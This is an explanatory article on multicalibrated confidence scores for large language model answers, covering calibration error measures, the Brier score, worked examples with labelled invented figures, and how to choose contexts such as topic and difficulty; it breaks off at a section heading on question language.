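# Multicalibrated confidence scores for large language model outputs: choosing the contexts to calibrate on

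## Calibration on average and calibration within groups

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so developers often attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that is supposed to be the probability that the answer is correct. An application can use the score to colour doubtful sentences, pass a question on to a person, or hold an answer back. These uses depend on the scores being calibrated, which means that about 80 in 100 of the answers that score 0.80 should be correct. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast of "70% rain".

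Calibration is a property of averages, so a score can be calibrated over all questions together while being too high on medical questions and too low on geography questions. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that the score be calibrated within each of many groups of questions, which may overlap. The idea grew out of research on fairness in predictions about people. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to language model outputs in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, and the notation below mostly follows theirs.

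### Pairs, labels and scores

Each confidence score applies to a prompt/completion pair, which is a prompt and the text the model produced for it. X denotes a pair drawn at random from those that occur when a system is in use. Its label Y is 1 if the completion is correct and 0 otherwise. The confidence score is a function f that assigns each pair X a number f(X) between 0 and 1.

Detommaso and colleagues take no position on what counts as correct. They assume only that someone has labelled a modest collection of pairs as good or bad, by whatever criterion suits the application. So a claim that a score is calibrated always tacitly depends on a way of grading and a mix of pairs. If users start asking different questions, or the graders become stricter, a score that was calibrated last month may no longer be.

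### Calibration and its error

All pairs that receive the same score p form a level set. Within a level set one can compare the score with the share of completions that are correct. The difference is the bias of the score at p:

Δ(p) = E[ Y − f(X) | f(X) = p ]

Here E stands for an average, and the vertical bar reads "among pairs for which". If Δ(0.80) is −0.10, then only 70% of the answers with a score of 0.80 are correct, and the score is overconfident there. The score is calibrated if Δ(p) is zero at every score p that actually occurs, which is the same as

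P( Y = 1 | f(X) = p ) = p.

Hardly any two pairs usually have the same raw score. The standard remedy is to round the scores to a grid, such as tenths, and treat the pairs that round to the same value as a level set.

Two summaries of the bias are in common use. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages its absolute size over the level sets, each weighted by how many pairs it holds:

ECE(f) = Σ P( f(X) = p ) · |Δ(p)|, summed over all scores p.

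The average squared calibration error (ASCE) averages Δ(p)² instead of |Δ(p)|. A score that is off by 0.10 everywhere has an ECE of 0.10 but an ASCE of only 0.01, so an ASCE that looks negligible in a table of results can correspond to a miss of ten percentage points.

(The ECE also has an older form, from work on classifiers. It turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction, "correct" if f(X) is at least ½, and compares the accuracy of that prediction with the larger of f(X) and 1 − f(X). With one score per bin the gaps come out the same.)

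### The Brier score

Calibration error leaves out something that users care about, namely whether the score tells good answers from bad ones. The Brier score, which is simply the mean squared error of the score, covers both:

Brier(f) = E[ (Y − f(X))² ]

Lower is better. An answer that scores 0.80 adds 0.04 to the average if it is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

The two parts come apart with a line of algebra. Take one level set, with score p, in which a share q of the completions is correct. The average squared error there is

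q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared bias Δ(p)². The second is the variance of a label that equals 1 with frequency q. Averaging over all level sets gives the decomposition

Brier(f) = ASCE(f) + E[ Var( Y | f(X) ) ],

squared calibration error plus the variance left within each score level. The leftover variance is small when the level sets are nearly pure, that is, when high-scoring answers are almost all right and low-scoring ones almost all wrong.

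The calibration term is easy to remove by replacing each score with the share correct in its level set. The computer scientist Aaron Roth proves in his draft textbook *Uncertain* that this lowers the Brier score by exactly the original calibration error. Relabelling the levels cannot reduce the remaining variance, because every pair in a level set has the same score. Separating those pairs requires further information about them.

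This also shows that calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its score is 0.80 on every answer. The score then has only one level set, in which 80% of the answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. As Roth points out, a constant score like this does not depend on the input.

### How an average hides error

Detommaso and colleagues give two tasks on which a model's reliability should differ greatly: naming the capitals of US states and supplying citations for theorems in functional analysis. State capitals are in every almanac, whereas a citation is correct only if its author, title and year are all right. The figures below are invented to illustrate their example. Half of the questions are of each kind, and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.80.

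| Invented figures | Score | Share correct | Share correct minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals (half of the questions) | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.17 |
| Citations in functional analysis (the other half) | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| All questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong in both halves, because the two errors cancel in the bottom row. A mathematician who asks only for citations is affected only by the error in the second row. If she trusts any answer that scores at least 0.75, she expects about 20 bad references in 100 and gets 37. A geography teacher sees scores that are too low and double-checks answers that hardly ever need it.

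The ASCE and the ECE are both zero here, so neither can detect the problem. The Brier score does register it, though only by comparison with a better score:

| Invented figures | Score on capitals | Score on citations | ASCE | Variance left | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Rough split | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.0049 | 0.1311 | 0.1360 |
| Exact split | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.1311 | 0.1311 |

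The rough split is worse calibrated than the constant, since it is 0.07 too low on capitals and 0.07 too high on citations. But it has a better Brier score, and most users would be better off with it. So a lower Brier score does not prove better calibration, and a confidence score that is better calibrated on average may be less useful. The constant ignores the difference between the two kinds of question, even though the prompt shows which kind is being asked.

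### Groups and multiaccuracy

The remedy is to name the kinds of pair that matter and check the score within each. A context is a property such as "asks for a citation", and the pairs that share it form a group. Formally, a group is a function g that equals 1 for pairs inside it and 0 for pairs outside. The groups in a collection G may overlap, so one pair can count as both a mathematics question and a high-school-level question. The one practical condition is that a system must be able to tell which groups a pair belongs to when it assigns the score, before anybody knows whether the answer is correct.

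The weaker of two requirements on such a collection is multiaccuracy, also called group-conditional unbiasedness. In each group, the average score must equal the share correct:

E[ Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1 ] = 0 for every group g in G.

The constant score of 0.80 fails this at once, with a bias of +0.17 on capitals and −0.17 on citations. The exact split passes.

Multiaccuracy requires only that predictions be right on average within each group, so errors inside a group can still cancel. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Everyone in a group has a true probability of ½, and a predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The group average is exactly right, but every prediction is off by ½, the largest error possible in this case.

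### Multicalibration

Multicalibration closes this gap by conditioning on the group and the score together. For a group g and a score p, let

Δ(p, g) = E[ Y − f(X) | f(X) = p and g(X) = 1 ]

be the bias among pairs that lie in the group and receive that score. Exact multicalibration means that Δ(p, g) is zero for every group in G and every score that occurs in it. With a single group that contains all pairs, this is ordinary calibration again.

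Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, set the two requirements side by side in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

- multiaccuracy: E[ g(X) · (Y − f(X)) ] ≈ 0
- multicalibration: E[ g(X) · (Y − p) | f(X) = p ] ≈ 0 at every score p

Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration, but Gopalan and colleagues stress that a multiaccurate score can still be overconfident within a group.

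Scores can satisfy both ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy without being multicalibrated, as another example with invented figures shows. A model answers 200 medical and 200 legal questions, and in each subject half of the answers score 0.60 and half score 0.80.

| Invented figures: share correct | Score 0.60 | Score 0.80 | Whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
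| Both subjects | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The bottom row matches the scores, so the score is calibrated overall. The right-hand column matches the average score of 0.70 in each subject, so the score is also multiaccurate. But all four inner cells are off by 0.10, which shows up only when each subject is checked at each score. In medicine, the difference in accuracy between answers scored 0.60 and 0.80 is twice as large as the difference in their scores. In law, the score carries no information about which answers are correct, so a lawyer who keeps only the answers scored 0.80 discards half of the answers without improving accuracy.

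### How much error to allow

With a finite number of labelled pairs nobody can make every Δ(p, g) exactly zero, so the working definition needs a measure of error and a tolerance. The measure is the group calibration error, or gASCE. It squares the bias and averages it over the scores that occur in the group:

gASCE(f, g) = E[ Δ(P, g)² | g(X) = 1 ], where P is the score of a random pair in the group.

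In the example above it is 0.01 for medicine and 0.01 for law. Detommaso and colleagues call a score α-approximately multicalibrated if

gASCE(f, g) < α / P( g(X) = 1 ) for every group g in G.

The denominator is the share of all pairs that lie in the group, so the tolerance loosens as groups get smaller. Suppose α is 0.001. A group with half of all pairs may have a squared error of up to 0.002, a typical miss of about 0.04. A group with one pair in a hundred may have a squared error of up to 0.1, a typical miss of about 0.32. For a group with one pair in a thousand, the limit is 1, which the squared error can never exceed, so the definition places practically no constraint on the scores in that group.

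The sliding scale is justified because the permitted miss grows as one over the square root of the group's share, and Roth notes that the error of the best available estimate from data grows at the same rate. Out of 10,000 labelled pairs, 5,000 fall in the large group and 100 in the small one. If about 80% are correct in each, the standard error of the measured share is 0.006 in the large group and 0.04 in the small one. These differ by a factor of seven, as do the tolerances. A tighter tolerance for the small group would require more precision than its labels can provide.

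Still, a score can satisfy the definition while badly misleading users of a rare programming language, who may be exactly the people for whom it was supposed to improve. Readers can conclude little about a small group from the label "multicalibrated" unless they also know α and the group's size.

Definitions also differ between papers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same tolerance for every group and exclude groups below a minimum size. Their α bounds the bias itself at each score level, except on a small fraction of the group. An α of 0.05 therefore gives a different guarantee under their definition than under the formula above.

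### Where the idea came from

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in a 2018 machine learning conference paper. The paper was about algorithms that predict things about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a mortgage, not about generated text. Calibration was already an old idea in forecasting, and fairness researchers had recently adopted it as a requirement that predictions, such as a lender's, be calibrated for each protected group, defined by race or sex for example.

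Hébert-Johnson and colleagues saw that a lender's predictions can be perfectly calibrated for a community and still deny a loan to every qualified applicant in it. If the community's members are on average unlikely to repay, the lender can simply assign that average to all of them. The constant score of 0.80 has the same problem, with the state capitals in the place of the qualified applicants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore required calibration on every subgroup that a simple enough computation could pick out from the data, for instance by combining four attributes, whether or not anyone had listed the subgroup as protected.

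They also proved that one can turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most slightly larger, and that any substantial change along the way is an improvement. The procedure, which a later section describes, repeatedly finds a group and a score level where the predictions are off and corrects them there.

### Why not the true probability of each pair?

Groups may seem a roundabout way to get at what a user wants to know, which is the chance that this particular answer is correct. In symbols, the ideal score would satisfy

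f(x) = P( Y = 1 | X = x ) for every single pair x.

Detommaso and colleagues raise two objections to this goal. The first is that the quantity may not make sense. Once the prompt and completion are fixed, the answer is usually either right or wrong, so its probability of being correct is 1 or 0. The ideal score would then be a perfect grader, which would leave little need for confidence scores. Roth (2025), in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, draws a related contrast between the chance of nine heads in sixteen coin flips, which anyone can test by repeating the flips, and the chance that Canada becomes the 51st US state before July, which no one can test by repetition.

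The other objection holds even where the probability does make sense, for example because graders disagree. Learning it for each pair would require observing every possible pair, and there are far too many. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, makes this precise. She considers procedures that take labelled examples and return, for a new input, an interval that contains the true probability 90% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. She proves that when no input ever repeats, such intervals cannot shrink to a point, however many examples there are.

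Two cases show why. In the first, every pair has a true probability of 0.80. In the second, each pair is already settled as right or wrong, with 80% right and no pattern to which. If no pair occurs twice, the labelled data look the same in both cases. A procedure that is valid in both therefore has to cover 0.80 for the first and 0 or 1 for the second. By Barber's formula, 90% intervals in the first case have an average length of at least 0.75, out of a possible 1, even with a million more labels.

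Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover text, because text is discrete and a short, popular question can recur many times with the same answer. For such pairs, one could count how often the answer is correct. But most longer prompts are unique, and for them the obstacle remains unless one assumes something about how correctness varies from pair to pair.

Groups do recur, so calibration within groups is the attainable substitute. With 1,000 labelled citation answers, one can estimate the share of citations that are correct to within about three percentage points, assuming only that the answers are a fair sample. Roth describes true probabilities as unbiased under every condition one could impose, and suggests that a given task may need only some of those conditions. The collection G lists the conditions someone has chosen to require. A constant score can satisfy them if G contains only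 the group of all pairs, but only the true probabilities can if G contains every possible set of pairs and the tolerance is zero.

Calibration within every possible group is out of reach, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an imaginary auditor to show why. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor can always find a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed a real difference, or those people may have been lucky. With language models the auditor's job is even easier, because the wrong answers that scored 0.80 form a set on which the score is off by 0.80. Only a perfect grader would pass such an audit, so we can fairly judge a score only on groups we could have recognised beforehand.

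Between the extremes, the number of labelled examples that suffices for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it. Greater precision increases it much faster, since halving their error tolerance α multiplies the bound by about 45. These are worst-case figures with unstated constants, so they are not suitable for setting a labelling budget. In *Calibration in the Age of AI*, a talk on more recent work, Roth reports matching lower bounds that settle how many examples multicalibration needs in the worst case.

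## Saying what the number means

A score of 0.80 has no definite meaning until someone completes a sentence such as this one:

*Among the answers scoring 0.80 that the March version of the model gave to a law firm's staff, where the question asked for a citation, 80% are correct, in the sense that a librarian can find the cited case.*

The sentence depends on four choices: the event (a librarian can find the case), the object being scored (a single answer), the population (one firm's questions and one version of the model) and the context (questions that ask for a citation). Changing any of these can make the sentence false even if every score stays the same.

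### Four choices behind one number

The meaning of a confidence score depends on the event it refers to. A case can exist without supporting the point for which the answer cites it. Suppose 100 cited cases each have a score of 0.80. If a librarian finds 80 of them, and a lawyer who reads those decides that 60 support the point, the score is calibrated for "exists" but 0.20 too high for "supports". In experiments, the event is often defined in the instruction to a second language model that grades the answers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for example, instructs the grader to accept an answer that is more specific or less specific than the reference answer, provided it still answers the question. Under such a rule, "Austria" may be accepted for a birthplace recorded as Vienna, which is good enough for a quiz but not for a passport form.

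The grader's mistakes also affect what the score measures. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, note that their method can use labels from another language model when true labels are missing. A score fitted to those labels estimates how often the grader approves. Suppose the grader accepts 96% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. If 75% of the answers in a batch are correct, the grader approves 80% of the batch, because 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80.

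A confidence score can describe a model's ability to answer a question or the correctness of one particular answer, and the difference is easy to overlook. Suppose a model is asked the same question ten times and answers "1912", the right year, eight times and "1921" twice. A score of 0.80 is exactly right for the model's ability to answer this question but badly wrong for the answer "1921", which is what matters to a reader who gets that answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) calls these two targets capability calibration and response calibration. The target for capability is μ, the share of correct outputs over endless samples from the same prompt. A score meant to estimate μ looks worse than it is when graded on single answers, because its Brier score then includes the leftover variance μ(1 − μ). For μ = 0.80, this adds 0.16 even if the score is perfect.

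A score can come before the answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to reply yes or no to whether it can answer a question accurately, before it writes any answer. That may be enough for deciding whether to send the question elsewhere, but it cannot distinguish the answer "1912" from the answer "1921". Detommaso and colleagues score prompt/completion pairs, so those two answers can receive different scores. A score can also apply to a meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share one score. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), some authors use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, while others keep "confidence" for the single response.

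The meaning of a score depends on the population of questions. Suppose that among answers scoring 0.80, 90% are right on routine questions and 60% on unusual ones. With two routine questions for every unusual one, 80% are right overall. If the mix shifts to half and half, 75% are right, even though the model, the grader and the scores haven't changed. A new version of the model can cause a larger error, as the example below shows.

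The context matters for the same reason it did with the state capitals and the citations. In an example from Manggala and colleagues, one user gets two wrong answers about countries and another gets two right answers about politics, all four with a confidence of 0.8. Each user wants to know how often answers with this score are right for questions like theirs.

### Three properties called calibration

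Papers on language models use the word "calibration" for at least three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) treat a language model as a probability distribution over text. They call the model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z occur, on average, in a share z of naturally occurring language, ideally the text from which the training data came. This definition does not depend on whether the information is true.

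They then prove that a model with this property must make some things up. Their example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. No rule predicts such facts, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. The proof uses an old statistical result: the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much of the world's future talk will concern facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never met. The training data do not distinguish the unseen true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. For at least 99% of training sets, and assuming that no unseen fact stands out in advance,

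hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all lunch posts appear only once, about half of the lunch sentences that a calibrated model writes are false.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts and to models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in most citations, since a published title usually appears in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

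Calibration by meaning, by contrast, depends on whether answers are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (using another language model where simple text matching was not enough) and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics problems and factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference.

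Later training often made this calibration worse. Of three versions of the Mistral-7B model, the base version and one trained further on sample answers were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between answers. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics even in base models. On grade-school problems, the models were unexpectedly underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the answers.

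Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training loss. If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from it would lower the loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. But training can find it only if the model can predict, before the first word, which answer it is likely to give. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The equivalence between calibration and having no such easy improvement left is fully proved, while the other steps rest on weaker theorems and on the experiments.

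The sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's word probabilities, also affects calibration. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, a 2026 AISTATS paper, reports that confidence in an answer's meaning is systematically miscalibrated when researchers fix the temperature by rule of thumb. Fitting the temperature instead consistently improved calibration.

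The confidence score of Detommaso and colleagues is a third quantity, a separate estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and it can be attached to any answer, whatever produced it. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has a tiny probability as a piece of text, because people write so many other sentences, but it is almost certainly correct as an answer. A model that invents half of its lunch stories can still come with a perfectly calibrated correctness score, which might be 0.50 for every story. Calibrating such a score does not change the model's weights, as Manggala and colleagues point out, so the answers are as accurate as before.

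### One answer, many classes

An answer is either right or wrong, so the 0.80 beside it is a frequency in some class of pairs to which the answer belongs. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that all probabilities are constructed in a similar way: someone reduces a situation to a few features and applies a rule to them. He discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation, though other doctors might have used other categories. In his view, she could rightly treat the figure as her own risk as long as she understood that it depended on a model.

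This dependence is the basis of an old objection, the reference class problem. A trainee might ask a legal question in French and request citations, and the share of correct answers may differ among legal questions, questions in French, requests for citations and questions from trainees. According to the objection, there is no clear reason to treat any one of these shares as the probability that this answer is correct.

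Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common claim that scores calibrated within groups "mean the same thing" for everybody. In her example, eight equally large groups of people, formed by race, age and sex, all receive a risk score of 8, read as an 80% chance of the outcome. The outcome occurs for 80% of people of each race and each age, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. The rate is 80% among white people and among 20-year-olds, 67.5% among women, and 70% among 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race and age does not settle which of these figures is her chance of the outcome.

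*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents multicalibration as a way to build individual scores that are consistent with the data for large numbers of arbitrarily chosen reference classes, so one need not pick a single class. With Hu's figures, giving every man a score of 0.925 and every woman 0.675 makes the score exact for each sex. It is still slightly off for race and age at each score. Among the women, the outcome occurs for 65% of those who are white and 70% of those who are Black, and likewise for 65% of the 20-year-olds and 70% of the 35-year-olds. The largest error in any of these classes has fallen from 12.5 percentage points to 2.5, and further corrections could reduce it again. Emily's race, age and sex previously gave estimates from 67.5% to 80%. Among women with her new score, they give estimates from 65% to 67.5%.

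Hu anticipates this reply and is not persuaded. More classes may make the predictions more accurate, she argues, but everyone's score would have a common meaning only if the list contained the right class for every person. Emily's case supports her, since the 70% figure for the smallest group now lies just outside the range that the broader classes suggest. So we can't claim that a multicalibrated score is the probability for this particular case, only that it matches the frequency in every class on the list, within the stated tolerance. Höltgen thinks that this is all anyone needs. He denies that the reference class problem is a genuine problem, since people can choose a prediction method by the sets on which they want it to be calibrated. For example, a law firm that would struggle to identify the "right" class for a given answer can still say which kinds of question it relies on.

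### When every listed class agrees and all of them mislead

The classes in Hu's example disagreed, which signalled a problem. Classes can also agree and all be badly wrong. Suppose a firm lists two contexts, A (the question is in French) and B (the question is about French law). Questions outside A are in English, and questions outside B are about English law. The four combinations are equally common, and every answer scores 0.50.

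| Invented figures: share correct at score 0.50 | About French law | About English law | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in French | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Asked in English | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both languages | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model does well when the language matches the legal system (both contexts hold, or neither does) and poorly when only one holds. The score is calibrated overall, on A, and on B, but it is off by 0.30 in every cell. The model correctly answers 80% of questions asked in French about French law, but someone who asks such a question can look under either heading, find 50%, and reasonably conclude that the figure is reliable.

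Adding one class to the list, "asked in French about French law", is enough to fix this table. The new class raises its cell to 0.80. The French questions still at 0.50 are then all about English law, so the check on context A detects their error and lowers their score to 0.20. The check on context B does the same for the English questions about French law. Only the English questions about English law remain at 0.50, and the overall check raises them to 0.80. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

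That was lucky in this example, because somebody had to think of the combination first. Listing all pairs of contexts does not protect against such errors in general. With three contexts, suppose 80% of the answers are correct when an even number of them hold and 20% when an odd number do. A score of 0.50 is then calibrated on each context and each pair, but is wrong by 0.30 in all eight cells.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein offer some help with classes that nobody thought of. Suppose a rival score gives 0.80 to the matching questions and 0.20 to the rest. For the answers on which the rival is higher, the firm's score predicts that 50% are correct and the rival predicts 80%. At least one must be wrong about this set, and a modest number of labels will show which. The disagreement identifies the missing class. Without a rival score, though, the firm in the table has nothing to alert it to that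 class.

### Acting above a threshold

In practice, users usually rely on an answer if its score is above some threshold and check it otherwise. Höltgen works out when such a rule performs as expected, using umbrellas as his example. Carrying one on a dry day gives a loss of 1, and being caught in the rain without one gives a loss of 3. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so one should carry it when p is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, the expected losses add up to the actual losses, and no other threshold does better over the period. The same calculation applies to answers, with p as the chance that the answer is correct. If checking gives a loss of 1 and relying on a wrong answer gives a loss of 5, skipping the check is better when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means at scores above 0.80.

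This allows a division of labour that Foster and Hart (2022) describe for businesses in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*. One team produces calibrated forecasts, and another treats them as probabilities when it decides what to do. However, Höltgen quotes Perdomo and Recht, who think that beyond a shared interpretation "calibration doesn't mean much". He answers that a calibrated forecast leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one that separates the cases equally well.

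A user who relies on every answer scored above 0.80 can estimate how many of them are wrong. Of 200 such answers with an average score of 0.90, about 20 will be wrong, though the user can't tell from the scores which ones. If the score is multicalibrated, the same calculation works for the citations among them, or for any other listed context that contains enough answers.

The count also isn't guaranteed to hold in an unlisted context. With a threshold of 0.40, the firm in the table relies on every answer and expects half of them to be wrong. But 20% are wrong for a lawyer in Paris who asks in French about French law, and 80% are wrong for a colleague in London who asks about the same law in English. With a threshold of 0.60, both lawyers check every answer, so the Paris lawyer spends time checking answers that are right 80% of the time.

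The sum also counts every mistake as equally harmful. Höltgen's general condition is calibration on sets of cases with equal stakes. A score can be calibrated over filing deadlines and spellings together while being overconfident only on the deadlines, where a mistake may do far more harm. High stakes are therefore a reason to add a context to the list. Höltgen considers calibration too much to hope for on a handful of grave decisions, and suggests that it may be sensible to be more cautious there than the expected harm alone would justify.

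Even the best threshold may not help much. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman imagines two equally calibrated predictors of a two-part outcome. Each predicts one part perfectly and gives no information about the other, so which is more useful depends entirely on the decision being made.

Users' own knowledge adds another complication. In the next table, they form their own view of an answer before they see its score.

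| Invented figures: share correct | Score 0.40 | Score 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| User doubtful (half of the answers at each score) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| User confident (the other half) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All answers | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The score is calibrated, and the users' own confidence is also informative, since 60% of the answers they trust are correct, compared with 40% of those they doubt. Suppose that relying on an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above 0.60. A user who is confident in an answer should then rely on it if it scores 0.40 and check it if it scores 0.60, which nobody who puts more trust in higher scores would do. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that there are infinitely many such situations, in which every rule that places more trust in higher scores is worse than the best rule,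 even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

A later paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), shows that a threshold is the best rule if the chance of the outcome never falls as either the machine's or the user's confidence rises. The right threshold may still depend on the user's confidence. A score calibrated separately at each level of the user's confidence meets this condition, because the share correct then equals the score whatever the user thought. To fit such a score, a system would have to ask users for their own view before showing them the number.

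## Choosing contexts from the prompt and the user

Any property of a question, or of the person who asks it, can define a context, so the supply of candidates is endless. Looking for places where the score is wrong does not narrow it much, since any split by topic, difficulty or domain may reveal some, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Five tests help to decide which contexts to use:

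- The system can tell whether a pair belongs to the context when it gives the answer.
- Someone relies on the score there.
- The score's errors differ there. Among pairs with the same score, the share correct is not the same inside the context as outside it.
- Enough labelled examples exist to measure the difference.
- The same question lands in the same context every time, whoever or whatever does the sorting.

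Detommaso and colleagues note that the system can use information about the user as well as the prompt to decide whether a pair belongs to a context.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, call a context externally important if people need the score to be right there whether or not the context predicts errors. Medicine is their main example. Such a context is worth checking regularly even if the score is accurate there today. (Contexts that nobody relies on can still be useful if they expose errors, as the next section explains.)

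A context is needed only when its answers are correct at a different rate from other answers with the same score. An ordinary correction, which depends only on the score, can handle many other differences. Suppose French answers all score 0.90 and 75% are correct, while English answers all score 0.60 and 45% are correct. One curve that lowers 0.90 to 0.75 and 0.60 to 0.45 fixes both without using the language.

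### Topic

Subjects such as medicine and law are easy to name, and the score's errors vary between them. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Detommaso and colleagues measured raw group errors from 0.024 in history to 0.178 in ethics, which correspond to typical misses of about 0.15 and 0.42. But raw figures overstate the case for calibrating by topic, since a single calibration curve for all topics might remove much of the error.

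Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer four sets of questions. They then compared two ways of correcting its confidence scores: replacing each score with the share of correct answers in its bin, without groups, and correcting the scores with topic groups.

| Question set | Brier score, no groups | Brier score, topics | Mean topic error, no groups | Mean topic error, topics |
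|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| PopQA (short answers) | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.009 |

Calibrating on topics helped on every dataset, but only a little on MMLU. It helped most on PopQA, where the model answered only 21% of the questions correctly. The error in the worst PopQA topic fell from 0.436 to 0.090. Confidence scores in that topic were still typically off by 0.30 (the square root of 0.090), though the worst of 34 topics will look bad partly by chance.

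A short list of subjects may provide enough contexts for calibration. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that the calibration of GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro was similar in most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering. Finding such exceptions requires measuring calibration separately in each subject, which is why *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) computes each measure within a domain before averaging.

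### Difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for the same pattern, using a preregistered analysis. Most question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so they built LifeEval, whose questions differ in little else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability.

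With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to noise in how confidence follows accuracy, which makes confidence change less than accuracy when the questions get harder.

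These averages alone do not show that difficulty has to be a context. The scores did fall on the harder questions, and a single curve that lowers 0.34 to 0.10 and raises 0.81 to 0.92 would correct much of the error. Whether difficulty is needed as a context depends on how closely a given model's score follows it. Michael and colleagues measured this by the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is about 0 if confidence falls as much as accuracy does and about 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for six chat models. For Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, it was 0.996. That model was about equally confident on hard and easy questions, so no curve fitted to its scores could separate them.

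Outside LifeEval, the difficulty of a question is hard to establish. If a hard question is one that the model usually gets wrong, the system cannot recognise it when it has to assign a confidence score. Human ratings are a poor substitute because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, and vice versa. Difficulty ratings from a model have their own biases. Visible features that tend to correlate with difficulty, such as a question's school level or the number of conditions it combines, are easier to assign consistently.

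### The language of the question

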